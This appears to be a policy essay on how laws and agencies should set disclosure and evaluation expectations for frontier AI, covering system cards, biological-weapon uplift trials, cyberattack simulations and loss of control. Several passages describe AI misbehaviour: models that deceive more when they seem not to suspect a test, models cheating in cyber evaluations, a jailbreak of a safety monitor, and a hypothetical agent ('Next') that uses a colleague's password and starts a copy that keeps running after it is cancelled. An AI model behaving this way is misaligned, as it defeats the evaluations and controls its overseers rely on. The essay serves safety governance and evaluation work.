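Recent cards differ in form as well as timing. OpenAI's February card for GPT-5.3-Codex set out benchmark results, outside tests and the number of hours testers spent attacking the model's safeguards. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google published two documents in November 2025, a model card and a separate report under its safety framework. Using two documents is fine as long as each refers to the other, but it makes comparisons harder, because a researcher who collected only the cards would underestimate what Google had disclosed.

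*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the broadest measurement of disclosure, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers found companies most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release.

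The fall of 18 points exaggerates the change, because the 2025 edition had new indicators and included companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The index also covers much more than severe risks. IBM scored high because it discloses a lot about its models, which doesn't mean its tests for biological weapons are better than those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Still, the range of scores from 14 to 95 suggests that technical difficulty isn't the main reason companies withhold information. The index was finished before SB 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline for measuring the law's effects but can't show whether the law works.

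### Why a score needs its conditions

A system card can be published on time with every required item and still mislead. For example, "Pro scored 20% on laboratory planning" is almost useless on its own. A usable version would be "Twelve of 60 novices completed the exercise using a web browser and Pro with its filters off, in one attempt of up to three hours. Four of 60 did so with the browser alone."

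**Safeguards.** A card needs results from tests with the filters off and with them on. Tests with the filters off measure what the model can do, which shows how bad things would be if someone stole the weights or got past the filters. Tests with the filters on show how well they work by measuring what an ordinary user can get out of the model. The EU code asks signatories to make a similar comparison of the risks.

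**Testers.** The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor much faster than OpenAI's testers did. This was one success by specialists, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. But a system card that reported only the results from OpenAI's testers would have made the monitor look much stronger.

A system card should state how many attempts the model had at each task. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Two companies could therefore test equally capable models and publish 5% and 64%. The 64% figure is more relevant to a hacker who can easily try again, while the 5% figure may be more relevant to a laboratory procedure that takes weeks and uses up scarce materials. The card should also state how long the model was allowed to reason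 and how much computing it used, because more of either often improves the result.

Astra's two scores show how much the software around a model, called its harness, can affect its performance. A developer that tests a model with a poor harness and sells it with a good one has tested a weaker product than the one its customers receive.

**Awareness of the test.** Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Suppose Larkfield runs 1,000 scenarios in which Pro could deceive its user, and Pro does so in two of them, a rate of 0.2%. In 900 of the scenarios, Pro writes in its reasoning that this may be a test, and both deceptions are among the other 100. The rate when Pro shows no suspicion is therefore 2%,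 ten times the overall rate.

Even the 2% is uncertain. It rests on only two cases, Pro may have suspected a test without writing that it did, and the scenarios that looked real may have differed in other ways. Larkfield should publish both rates and explain how it looked for signs of suspicion.

Readers also need examples from the tests themselves. The EU code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If a scoring program wrongly marked 10% of Pro's answers as failures, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including at least one of these errors (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 88% for 20 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but readers of a public card cannot, so an American law should require a larger sample wherever publishing it is safe.

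## Writing expectations on biological weapons

SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" with weapons, while the FRONTIER Act covers assistance "that is not publicly available". Anthropic's proposal names only biological weapons and does not specify how good the assistance must be. These differences matter most for a model that has no secret information.

### A model that only explains published facts

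Suppose Larkfield sells Guide, a model that finds and clearly explains published science but produces no original ideas. Guide could still give expert-level assistance, since human experts also spend much of their time explaining published work. Larkfield would rely on SB 53's exclusion for public information, which applies if people can get the information elsewhere "in a substantially similar form", according to the text at Counsel Stack.

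It is unclear whether the exclusion covers a plan that Guide put together from 20 papers. Larkfield could argue that every fact in the plan is public, and an official could answer that no public document contains the plan. The official has the better argument, because the word "form" would add very little if only the facts counted.

Putting facts together can greatly improve a beginner's chance of getting every step of a project right. Suppose a project has 20 independent steps, and a beginner has a 90% chance of finding and understanding the right advice for each one. The chance of getting all 20 right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If Guide raises the chance for each step to 98%, the chance of getting all 20 right rises to about 67%.

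The FRONTIER Act has the same exclusion, but under its main test Larkfield could also claim that Guide's assistance is itself "publicly available", because anyone can buy access to Guide. A court would probably reject this claim, since accepting it would exempt every model sold to the public. Still, the U.S. House text would be safer if it said "not publicly available from a source other than a foundation model".

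| What Guide does for someone making a weapon | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's category, with SB 53's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a page of a biology textbook | doesn't count | doesn't count | doesn't count |
| Turns 20 biology papers into one plan | probably counts | unclear | probably counts |
| Works out why the person's own experiment failed | counts if the advice is expert-level | counts | counts if the advice is expert-level |
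| Gives the same advice about a nerve agent | counts if the advice is expert-level | counts | outside the category |

The difference in the last row matters in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, reports that experts rated the model's uplift on chemical weapons at or near the level of a specialist, which was higher than the median rating for biology. Under Anthropic's proposal, a developer could leave such a finding out of its risk report. Anthropic's framework for complying with SB 53 covers all four kinds of weapon, so a federal law with the narrower category would require less than the company already does.

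### Where the companies draw the line

Companies' thresholds are more specific than the statutes. The OpenAI entries below come from its 2025 framework, and the Google DeepMind entry from the September 2025 version of its framework.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Kind of weapon | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | known, chemical or biological | "significantly help" them make or obtain the weapon and use it |
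| Anthropic, CB-2 | a well-resourced team | new, chemical or biological | "functionally substitute" for one of a few world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, High | novices with a basic relevant background | known, chemical or biological | give meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | an expert, or nobody | new and highly dangerous, or already regulated if no human takes part | enable the expert to develop it, or do all the work through connected equipment |
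| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | people with low to medium resources | chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | add to the expected harm on a severe scale in set scenarios |

CB-1 and High are similar, but the thresholds for more advanced help differ enough that companies could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. For example, they could disagree if Pro halved the time a well-funded team of biologists needed to develop a new weapon and raised its chance of success from 2% to 4%, when the team already had every specialist it needed.

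The chance of a successful attack has doubled, whichever threshold applies. Pro wouldn't cross CB-2, because it didn't replace anyone. It might reach OpenAI's Critical level, depending on whether "enable" includes making an already possible project easier. The team has too much money to count under Google DeepMind's threshold, although a poorer team with the same improvement might. Under SB 53, the help would probably be expert-level.

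Small changes in wording can also reverse the result. Pro would probably have crossed the version of CB-2 that Anthropic rewrote in May, two weeks before the judgment on Mythos 5. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, that version covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Anthropic brought five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July, so a law that relied on a company's own threshold would need to specify the version.

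### The choice of baseline

Uplift is relative to a baseline, so a developer can change the result by changing the baseline. In Larkfield's December report, 12 of 60 novices completed a planning exercise with Pro. The table also includes an invented result for a competitor's free model.

| What the comparison group used | Successes out of 60 | Uplift from the current Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines without AI | 4 | 3.0 times |
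| Pro before its August update | 7 | 1.7 times |
| The best free model from a competitor | 10 | 1.2 times |

Larkfield could truthfully report any of these. The comparison without AI fits the statutes best, because they don't let a developer excuse its model by pointing to another foundation model. It also shows when a series of small improvements has added up to a large one.

OpenAI's 2021 baseline has a similar purpose, but researchers can't recreate the internet of 2021 for volunteers, because search engines now put AI summaries above their results and AI has written many web pages. Researchers can approximate it by blocking AI services and summaries.

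If a competitor's free model gives almost the same help as Pro, withholding Pro will protect few people. Comparing the two models is therefore relevant to whether a government should block Pro, but not to whether Pro is dangerous. A developer should report how Pro compares with having no AI, and can add the comparison with a competitor's model if it wishes.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

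*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet with AI tools blocked, or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off.

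The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The researchers decided in advance that their main result would be how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and a larger share of it reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they hadn't planned, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

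The interval includes a modest disadvantage, no effect and more than a doubling, but it is fairly good evidence against a tripling. The estimate applies to a typical laboratory task, so it doesn't mean that AI made a biological attack 1.4 times as likely.

The main result is weaker evidence than it looks because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core sequence, but only 6.6% did. At that rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

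The trial supports the claim that mid-2025 chatbots didn't make most beginners competent at laboratory work within eight weeks. It also shows that a model's exam results poorly predict how much it helps a beginner. The models often suggested wrong materials for one task, and the beginners struggled to get accurate answers. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

The trial by Hong and colleagues can't show that the models of 2026 are safe, or that trained scientists would gain as little from AI as beginners did. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, so the trial provides no evidence on whether AI helps people set up a laboratory or get materials. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. The researchers warn against using the result as a worst-case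 estimate.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three developers, helped fund the study. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. The researchers also registered their plan in advance and judged the results without knowing who had used AI, which makes bias less likely.

#### Other trials

A computer-based study from the same month found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This interval doesn't overlap with the laboratory trial's, but the two results are compatible because a model can give someone the right answer without being able to do the physical laboratory work for them. Larkfield's planning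 exercise is closer to the computer study, so a developer that used only such exercises could overstate the danger from beginners.

Companies have published few trials of their own. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven developers to have reported a trial as of July 2025. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. No published trial appears to have repeated the laboratory work with 2026 models.

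Developers have therefore had to act without a clear answer. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. One of these models was Claude Opus 4, which some of the laboratory trial's 153 participants could use. The trial would be a reason to drop the safeguards if keeping them required proof of danger, but not if dropping them required proof of safety, so a law has to say which proof it requires.

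### Why Mythos 5 didn't cross the threshold

Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model in June 2026, as it had several earlier models. It found CB-2 much harder to judge, concluding that the model fell short of that threshold but could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The strongest evidence for crossing CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

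Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 could cancel out a specialist's advantage on some tasks. But all six teams had the model, so the exercise doesn't show how large that advantage would have been without it. The sample was also very small. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five.

Other evidence was mixed. Several of the experts who tested the model said it did work they would otherwise have given to a specialist consultant. However, it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it sometimes carried out plans after identifying mistakes in them. In another exercise, five three-person teams used it to plan a catastrophic attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic couldn't test whether the model's biological designs would work.

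Anthropic's conclusion is reasonable if CB-2 is about replacing a world-leading specialist. But it is much less reassuring about the overall risk, because Anthropic also thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams and "materially increase their chances of success". Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty.

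Anthropic didn't base its safeguards only on the threshold. It added filters to Fable 5, the version for general use, that send advanced biology questions to an older model, and it limited the unfiltered version to vetted users. These measures don't help if someone steals the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and very capable state could have a significant chance of getting the unfiltered abilities, though it doesn't believe that such states are making this a priority.

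Anthropic reached the same result for Claude Opus 5 in July and for Mythos 5.1 in September, the latter "with some uncertainty". In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed that the model probably doesn't cross CB-2, but they had concerns about the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human competitors on one automated task had two to ten times as many resources as the model, so its score may understate its ability. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check its conclusion on these weapons, as it had for some other risks.

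### A model expectation

An agency could turn these lessons into a rule like this:

1. The developer must assess how much a model helps two kinds of attacker. One is a person with a science degree but no specialist training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The other is a well-funded team of trained scientists that wants to make a known or new one.
2. The developer must compare people who use the model with similar people who have the internet but no AI. It may add other comparisons.
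3. For the lone attacker, the evidence must include a randomised trial of harmless practical work. For the team, it must include exercises in which outside experts work with and without the model, and graders don't know which teams had it. Participants must have the model without its safeguards, good tools, and training in how to use it.
4. Unless the evidence rules out a doubling of an attacker's chance of success, the developer must treat the model as dangerous in the hands of that attacker.
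5. The developer must then show how often skilled testers get past the safeguards on each route to the model, and how well it protects the weights against that attacker. It must also report how often the safeguards block legitimate work.
6. The developer must publish the comparisons, the number of participants, the results with their intervals, and its conclusion. It must give the exact tasks, the names of dangerous agents, the transcripts and any working way past the safeguards to the agency alone.

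Under point 4, weak evidence counts against the developer. The models in the laboratory trial would count as dangerous in the hands of a novice, because an uplift of 2.62 is still possible. So would Pro, whose uplift of 3.0 has a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 8.8. Larkfield couldn't avoid the safeguards by running an even smaller trial. Whether or not Mythos 5 could replace a specialist, it would count as dangerous in the hands of a well-funded team unless Anthropic could rule out a doubling. If Anthropic couldn't, it would have to give the agency evidence on how well it protects the weights from a state.

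Setting the limit at a doubling is a political choice, and an agency might prefer a lower limit. A safe model must also be able to pass. Suppose a model gives no help at all and 6.6% of people without AI complete the tasks, as in the laboratory trial. A developer would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. If the tasks were easier and 30% completed them without AI, about 76 people in each group would be enough, roughly the size of the trial that Hong and colleagues ran. The agency should therefore approve tasks that a fair number of beginners can finish.

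Even a well-designed trial is slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. An agency could pay for one shared trial a year, using several companies' models, and let developers rely on computer tests between trials. It could require stronger safeguards immediately after a bad result in a computer test, but a good result shouldn't be enough to remove them, since it wouldn't show how the model performs in practical work.

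Point 6 would withhold little that the public needs. Hong and colleagues published their design and success rates after an advisory board that included biosecurity and national security experts considered the risks. The hazardous details in a company's tests are mostly the specific agents and methods, and a reader can judge the size of an effect without them.

The rule would also cause false alarms, so developers should report blocked work. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi complains that Fable 5 sends a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to the weaker model. Anthropic says it accepted less precise filters to launch sooner. A student who gets a slightly worse answer loses little, but a vaccine researcher could lose weeks. If 2% of Larkfield's blocked questions came from possible attackers and 98% from ordinary scientists, the agency could require better filters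 or a quick way for scientists to prove who they are.

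## Writing expectations on cyberattacks

A model can help a person who directs a cyberattack, or it can carry one out itself after someone gives it a goal. SB 53 covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight, while the FRONTIER Act also covers help with a "cyber weapon". The California definitions at Counsel Stack do not include one for "cyberattack", and the U.S. House of Representatives text defines neither "cyberattack" nor "cyber weapon".

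### Helping an attacker and attacking alone

Suppose three people use Larkfield's Pro against a group of hospitals, and each does enough damage to count as catastrophic. A skilled hacker asks Pro for help with a few hard problems and does the rest herself. An amateur approves every step Pro suggests without understanding any of them. A third person gives Pro a one-sentence instruction and takes no further part in the attack.

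SB 53 probably covers the person who went to bed, because nobody supervised the model. The amateur's case depends on whether approving steps blindly counts as "meaningful" oversight. The skilled hacker falls outside the definition because she watched the model closely, although she may be the most dangerous of the three. It makes little sense to exclude an attack for that reason.

The FRONTIER Act would probably cover all three, as long as Pro's help to the hacker wasn't publicly available and a court agreed that she was building a "cyber weapon". That term fits a destructive program better than a break-in with a stolen password. Anthropic's proposal lists "offensive cyber operations" without separating these two kinds of attack, but it recommends SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so it may have the same gap. The EU code more clearly covers both lowering the barriers for attackers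 and increasing the damage they can do, including through automation. An American law could cover a model that materially contributes to a cyberattack, "whether or not a person directs it".

### Why the same skill serves defenders

Companies pay security testers to break into their networks and find flaws that need fixing. Criminals look for the same flaws. The two groups differ in whether they have permission and what they do with the flaws they find, and a model often can't distinguish between them.

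The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this by having several leading models search a copy of its own research platform for set-up mistakes. AISI reports that every model found something worth fixing. The test also showed that one basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the models' activity as a security event.

A rule based on capability alone would therefore classify a better tool for repairing software as a more dangerous product, and the tool would in fact be both more useful and more dangerous. If the rule banned models above a certain level, hospitals and banks would lose the tool too, and attackers might still get a similar one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI analysis from the summer of 2026, which put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones.

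Delaying a model's release is valuable only if defenders use the delay. If a developer withholds the model from everybody for six months, attackers may have an equivalent by the end and no flaws will have been fixed. Giving verified defenders access during those months lets them repair some of their systems first. The model's capability should determine when a developer needs stronger controls, and those controls should depend on who the user is.

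### What the companies count as dangerous

OpenAI has the most detailed thresholds. The table takes OpenAI's High level from its 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's threshold from the September 2025 version of its framework.

| Company | Threshold for cyberattacks |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. |
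| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model finds unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working attacks on them, or it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. |
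| Anthropic | Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold. It named the automation of sophisticated, destructive attacks as an ability to investigate. |

A model that breaks into thousands of badly protected small businesses but fails against any well-run bank could reach OpenAI's High level by removing a bottleneck, but not its Critical level. Google DeepMind would have to estimate the total harm, which depends on how many criminals use the model and how much they steal. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave no threshold to apply, but Anthropic covers cyber offence in the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53.

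### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI also began monitoring all use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

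Firmer evidence came over the next three and a half weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that test material had reached the training data, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and built working attacks from them. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra Critical.

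Irregular, an outside evaluator, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may be compatible, because a hardened browser is different from a fully hardened company. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify what "hardened" means or how many systems count as "many". OpenAI sensibly chose the more cautious reading, but a regulator would have struggled to show that a company choosing the less cautious one was wrong.

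Despite the designation, OpenAI judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release the model. It began the rollout on 3 September and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) the same day. A small group of testers got the advanced cybersecurity abilities first, with more defenders to get access later through the Daybreak Blue programme. Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity work. On OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters and account monitoring have to deal with the requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

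OpenAI has kept this arrangement for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports, citing The Guardian, that the public version has stricter limits and that users must pass a separate check to use its cybersecurity functions.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Companies' own tests are hard to compare, so AISI's simulations are some of the most useful public evidence. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a small company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to copy sensitive data from a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

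A run counts as successful only if the model completes the whole attack. The researchers also group the steps into nine milestones to measure partial progress. They allow up to 100 million tokens per run (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs.

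Ten runs are too few to be sure that the newer version was better on this test. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. However, the newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI points out that a model's abilities can jump without a new release.

The number of complete runs measures how well a model attacks alone. It probably understates how much the model would help a person, who could step in wherever it got stuck. A model that reliably completes 31 of 32 steps would score zero complete runs out of ten, yet be extremely useful to a hacker who can do the last step. A developer that reports only complete runs would leave out the harm from models helping human attackers, which SB 53 already covers poorly.

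### What an undefended network shows

The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access. On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder simulation, Zero Energy, which it built with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

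| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planted route to the goal | yes | no |
| Automated defences | no | yes |
| Security staff | no | no |
| Goal | copy protected data | obtain a credential for the research network's main administrator account |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | close to completing it on average | no complete runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | not in the published comparisons | 11 of 11 finished runs |
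| GPT-6.2 Astra | not in the published comparisons | 12 of 12 runs |

The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both models received the goal but no hints. They designed their own experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier simulations. AISI thinks this supports OpenAI's Critical rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

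Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many of the result's serious limits. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords. One important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network also had no cloud services or real users, unlike most companies' networks.

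However, AISI thinks the models can probably do more than they showed, and the National Cyber Security Centre notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. The Centre also warned against treating the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

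Security staff are therefore the most important thing missing from the test. Irregular's results give a hint of how much they might matter. Astra, the newer model, was clearly better than Sol at finding and using flaws, but it scored about the same on tasks that involve evading detection (52% against Sol's 51%).

Security teams that stop most attacks may still not provide enough protection, because an attacker can try many targets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Suppose an attacker got the model without safeguards and tried it once against each of 100 companies, and security teams stopped 90 of the attacks. At $168 per attempt, the attacker would have broken into ten companies for $16,800. The 90% is invented, and real attacks would have other costs, but the example shows that a low success rate against defended targets isn't enough to establish that the risk is low. Anyone who tests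 a model against active defenders should report how often they stopped the model, how long they took, and how much the model had done by then.

### How fast the abilities grow

AISI also gives models shorter, separate tasks and estimates the length of task they can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and AISI couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun.

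These estimates are rough. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the tests can no longer measure their upper limit. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, which understates what the models can do. But no single model has much effect on the 4.7-month figure, which stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out.

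The two estimates of doubling time have very different consequences for a law. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a model that can handle 16-minute tasks. If Congress revised a test two years later, task length would have grown to about two hours with an eight-month doubling time, or about nine hours with a 4.7-month doubling time. AISI warns that its curve isn't a forecast, but even the slower rate means an eightfold increase.

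### Why a test in a statute would age

If Congress had passed a law in March 2026 requiring extra safeguards for any model able to complete The Last Ones, it would have covered no publicly released model at the time. By the summer, Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing the test on average, so it could hardly have distinguished them from stronger models. Yet on Zero Energy, Sol failed every run, while Astra succeeded in every run it finished.

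Choosing a harder test would have helped for only a few months. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In September, OpenAI released the first model to solve it. If a statute named a test, developers would also know which test to train for or avoid doing well on. Even without that incentive, AISI has found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

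An agency that kept an updated list of accepted tests would need people who can build those tests. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, that cyber capability has no agreed evaluation method yet. She also warns that the companies that know most about the technology could influence an agency that keeps updating its standards. Public consultation reduces that danger but takes time. The FRONTIER Act would partly avoid the delay by making licensed verifiers explain how their methods will keep up with new technology, and the official could revoke a licence if those methods became obsolete.

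A threshold based on effect would last longer. The law could define it as the ability to take control of a well-defended company network without human help, and let the evidence used to show that ability change over time. OpenAI's Critical level is close to this. The disagreement about "hardened" shows that such a threshold needs a published description of the defences, including how recently the owner installed software updates, what monitoring software runs, and whether staff respond to alarms. That description would also need revising, but far less often than a test.

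Anthropic's proposal already includes a duty to compare each model with the last report, and this duty needs no threshold. The comparison works only if the developer runs the old model on the new test. AISI ran the older model, Sol, on Zero Energy, so readers can see that the test separates the two generations. If AISI had published only Astra's perfect score, readers couldn't have told whether the test was easy. But a comparison can't show whether a model is dangerous, because a developer whose last model could already break into a bank could truthfully report no change.

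The best arrangement would use all three: the statute would name an effect, the agency would list tests, and every risk report would include a comparison. Anthropic also sensibly proposes that a national AI institute build and maintain the cyber tests with intelligence agencies and national laboratories, which know more about real attacks than an AI company does.

### A rule for cyber risk

The agency's rule could read as follows:

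1. The developer must assess what the model adds for a person directing an attack and what it can do alone when given only a goal. Results must include partial progress as well as complete runs.
2. Testers must give the model the best tools the developer can reasonably build or obtain. At least one test must include defenders who respond to alarms. Because AI agents have attacked real systems during such tests, the developer must isolate them from the internet.
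3. The developer must report results at a small, fixed limit on effort, for comparison with earlier models, and at a limit high enough that extra effort no longer helps much. It must run its previous strongest model on any new test.
4. The developer must test the model with safeguards off, then measure how often skilled testers get past the safeguards on each route to it.
5. If the evidence can't rule out that the unguarded model could take control of a network with the defences the agency has described, only verified defenders may use its advanced cyber abilities. The developer must apply matching controls to its own staff and protect the weights.
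6. The developer must report how many defenders applied for access, how many got it and how long they waited. It must also report how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate work.
7. The developer must hire testers to pose as attackers using ordinary accounts, and report how many it caught and how quickly.
8. The developer must publish the results and its conclusion. It must send details of unrepaired flaws only to those who can fix them and to the agency.

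Point 3 wouldn't cost much. Ten runs of Zero Energy would cost about $4,300 at GPT-6 Astra's median of $429 per run, which is trivial for a company of this size. Building a realistic network is the expensive part, so it makes sense for the government to build one and share it.

Point 7 matters because a filter that looks at one conversation can miss an attack spread over many. Suppose Larkfield hires testers to run 40 mock attacks, and its monitors catch 30 of them, after a median of nine hours, and miss the other 10. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5.3, so Larkfield would have interrupted a typical attack of that kind but not the fastest one. If Larkfield wrote only "We monitor for misuse", readers would not learn how many attacks its monitors miss or how long they take to catch the rest.

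The restriction in point 5 would have applied to Astra, and OpenAI's staged release resembles it. It would be much harder on developers that want to publish a model's weights, because nobody can limit a downloaded model to verified defenders. In practice, an American company couldn't publish the weights of a model above the threshold. That would be a large loss for researchers and for companies that prefer to run their own models, and developers abroad might publish similar models anyway. AISI expects that open-weight models could reach comparable abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*. Once a freely available model catches up, the restriction would mostly keep these abilities from people who obey the law, so the agency should review it whenever that happens.

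Small organisations may also struggle to benefit from verified access. A rural hospital or a water company may not have the security staff that a bank has to apply for access and use the model well. Anthropic proposes public funding for engineers and shared security centres to help such operators. It also wants the government to prepare for 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as today and to handle each within seven days. Without such measures, defenders given early access could still be left with more flaws than they have time to fix.

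## Writing expectations on loss of control

A developer has lost control of a model when its staff can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the model. The EU's Code of Practice describes the risk in nearly the same terms. SB 53, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's proposal all use the phrase "loss of control" in their lists of incidents that a developer must report, but none defines it.

### Misuse, malfunction and exceeding instructions

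Larkfield's engineers could run into four different problems with Next:

- A dishonest employee tells Next to copy customers' card numbers, and it does. This is misuse, because Next is doing what a person asked.
- Next misreads a file name and deletes a database. This is a malfunction.
- An engineer asks Next to make a program run faster. Next finds a colleague's password and uses it to take computing power from another team. It has exceeded its instructions, but it stops when the engineer tells it to.
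- Next does the same thing, and also starts a second copy of the job that keeps running after the engineer cancels the first. Larkfield has lost control of that copy.

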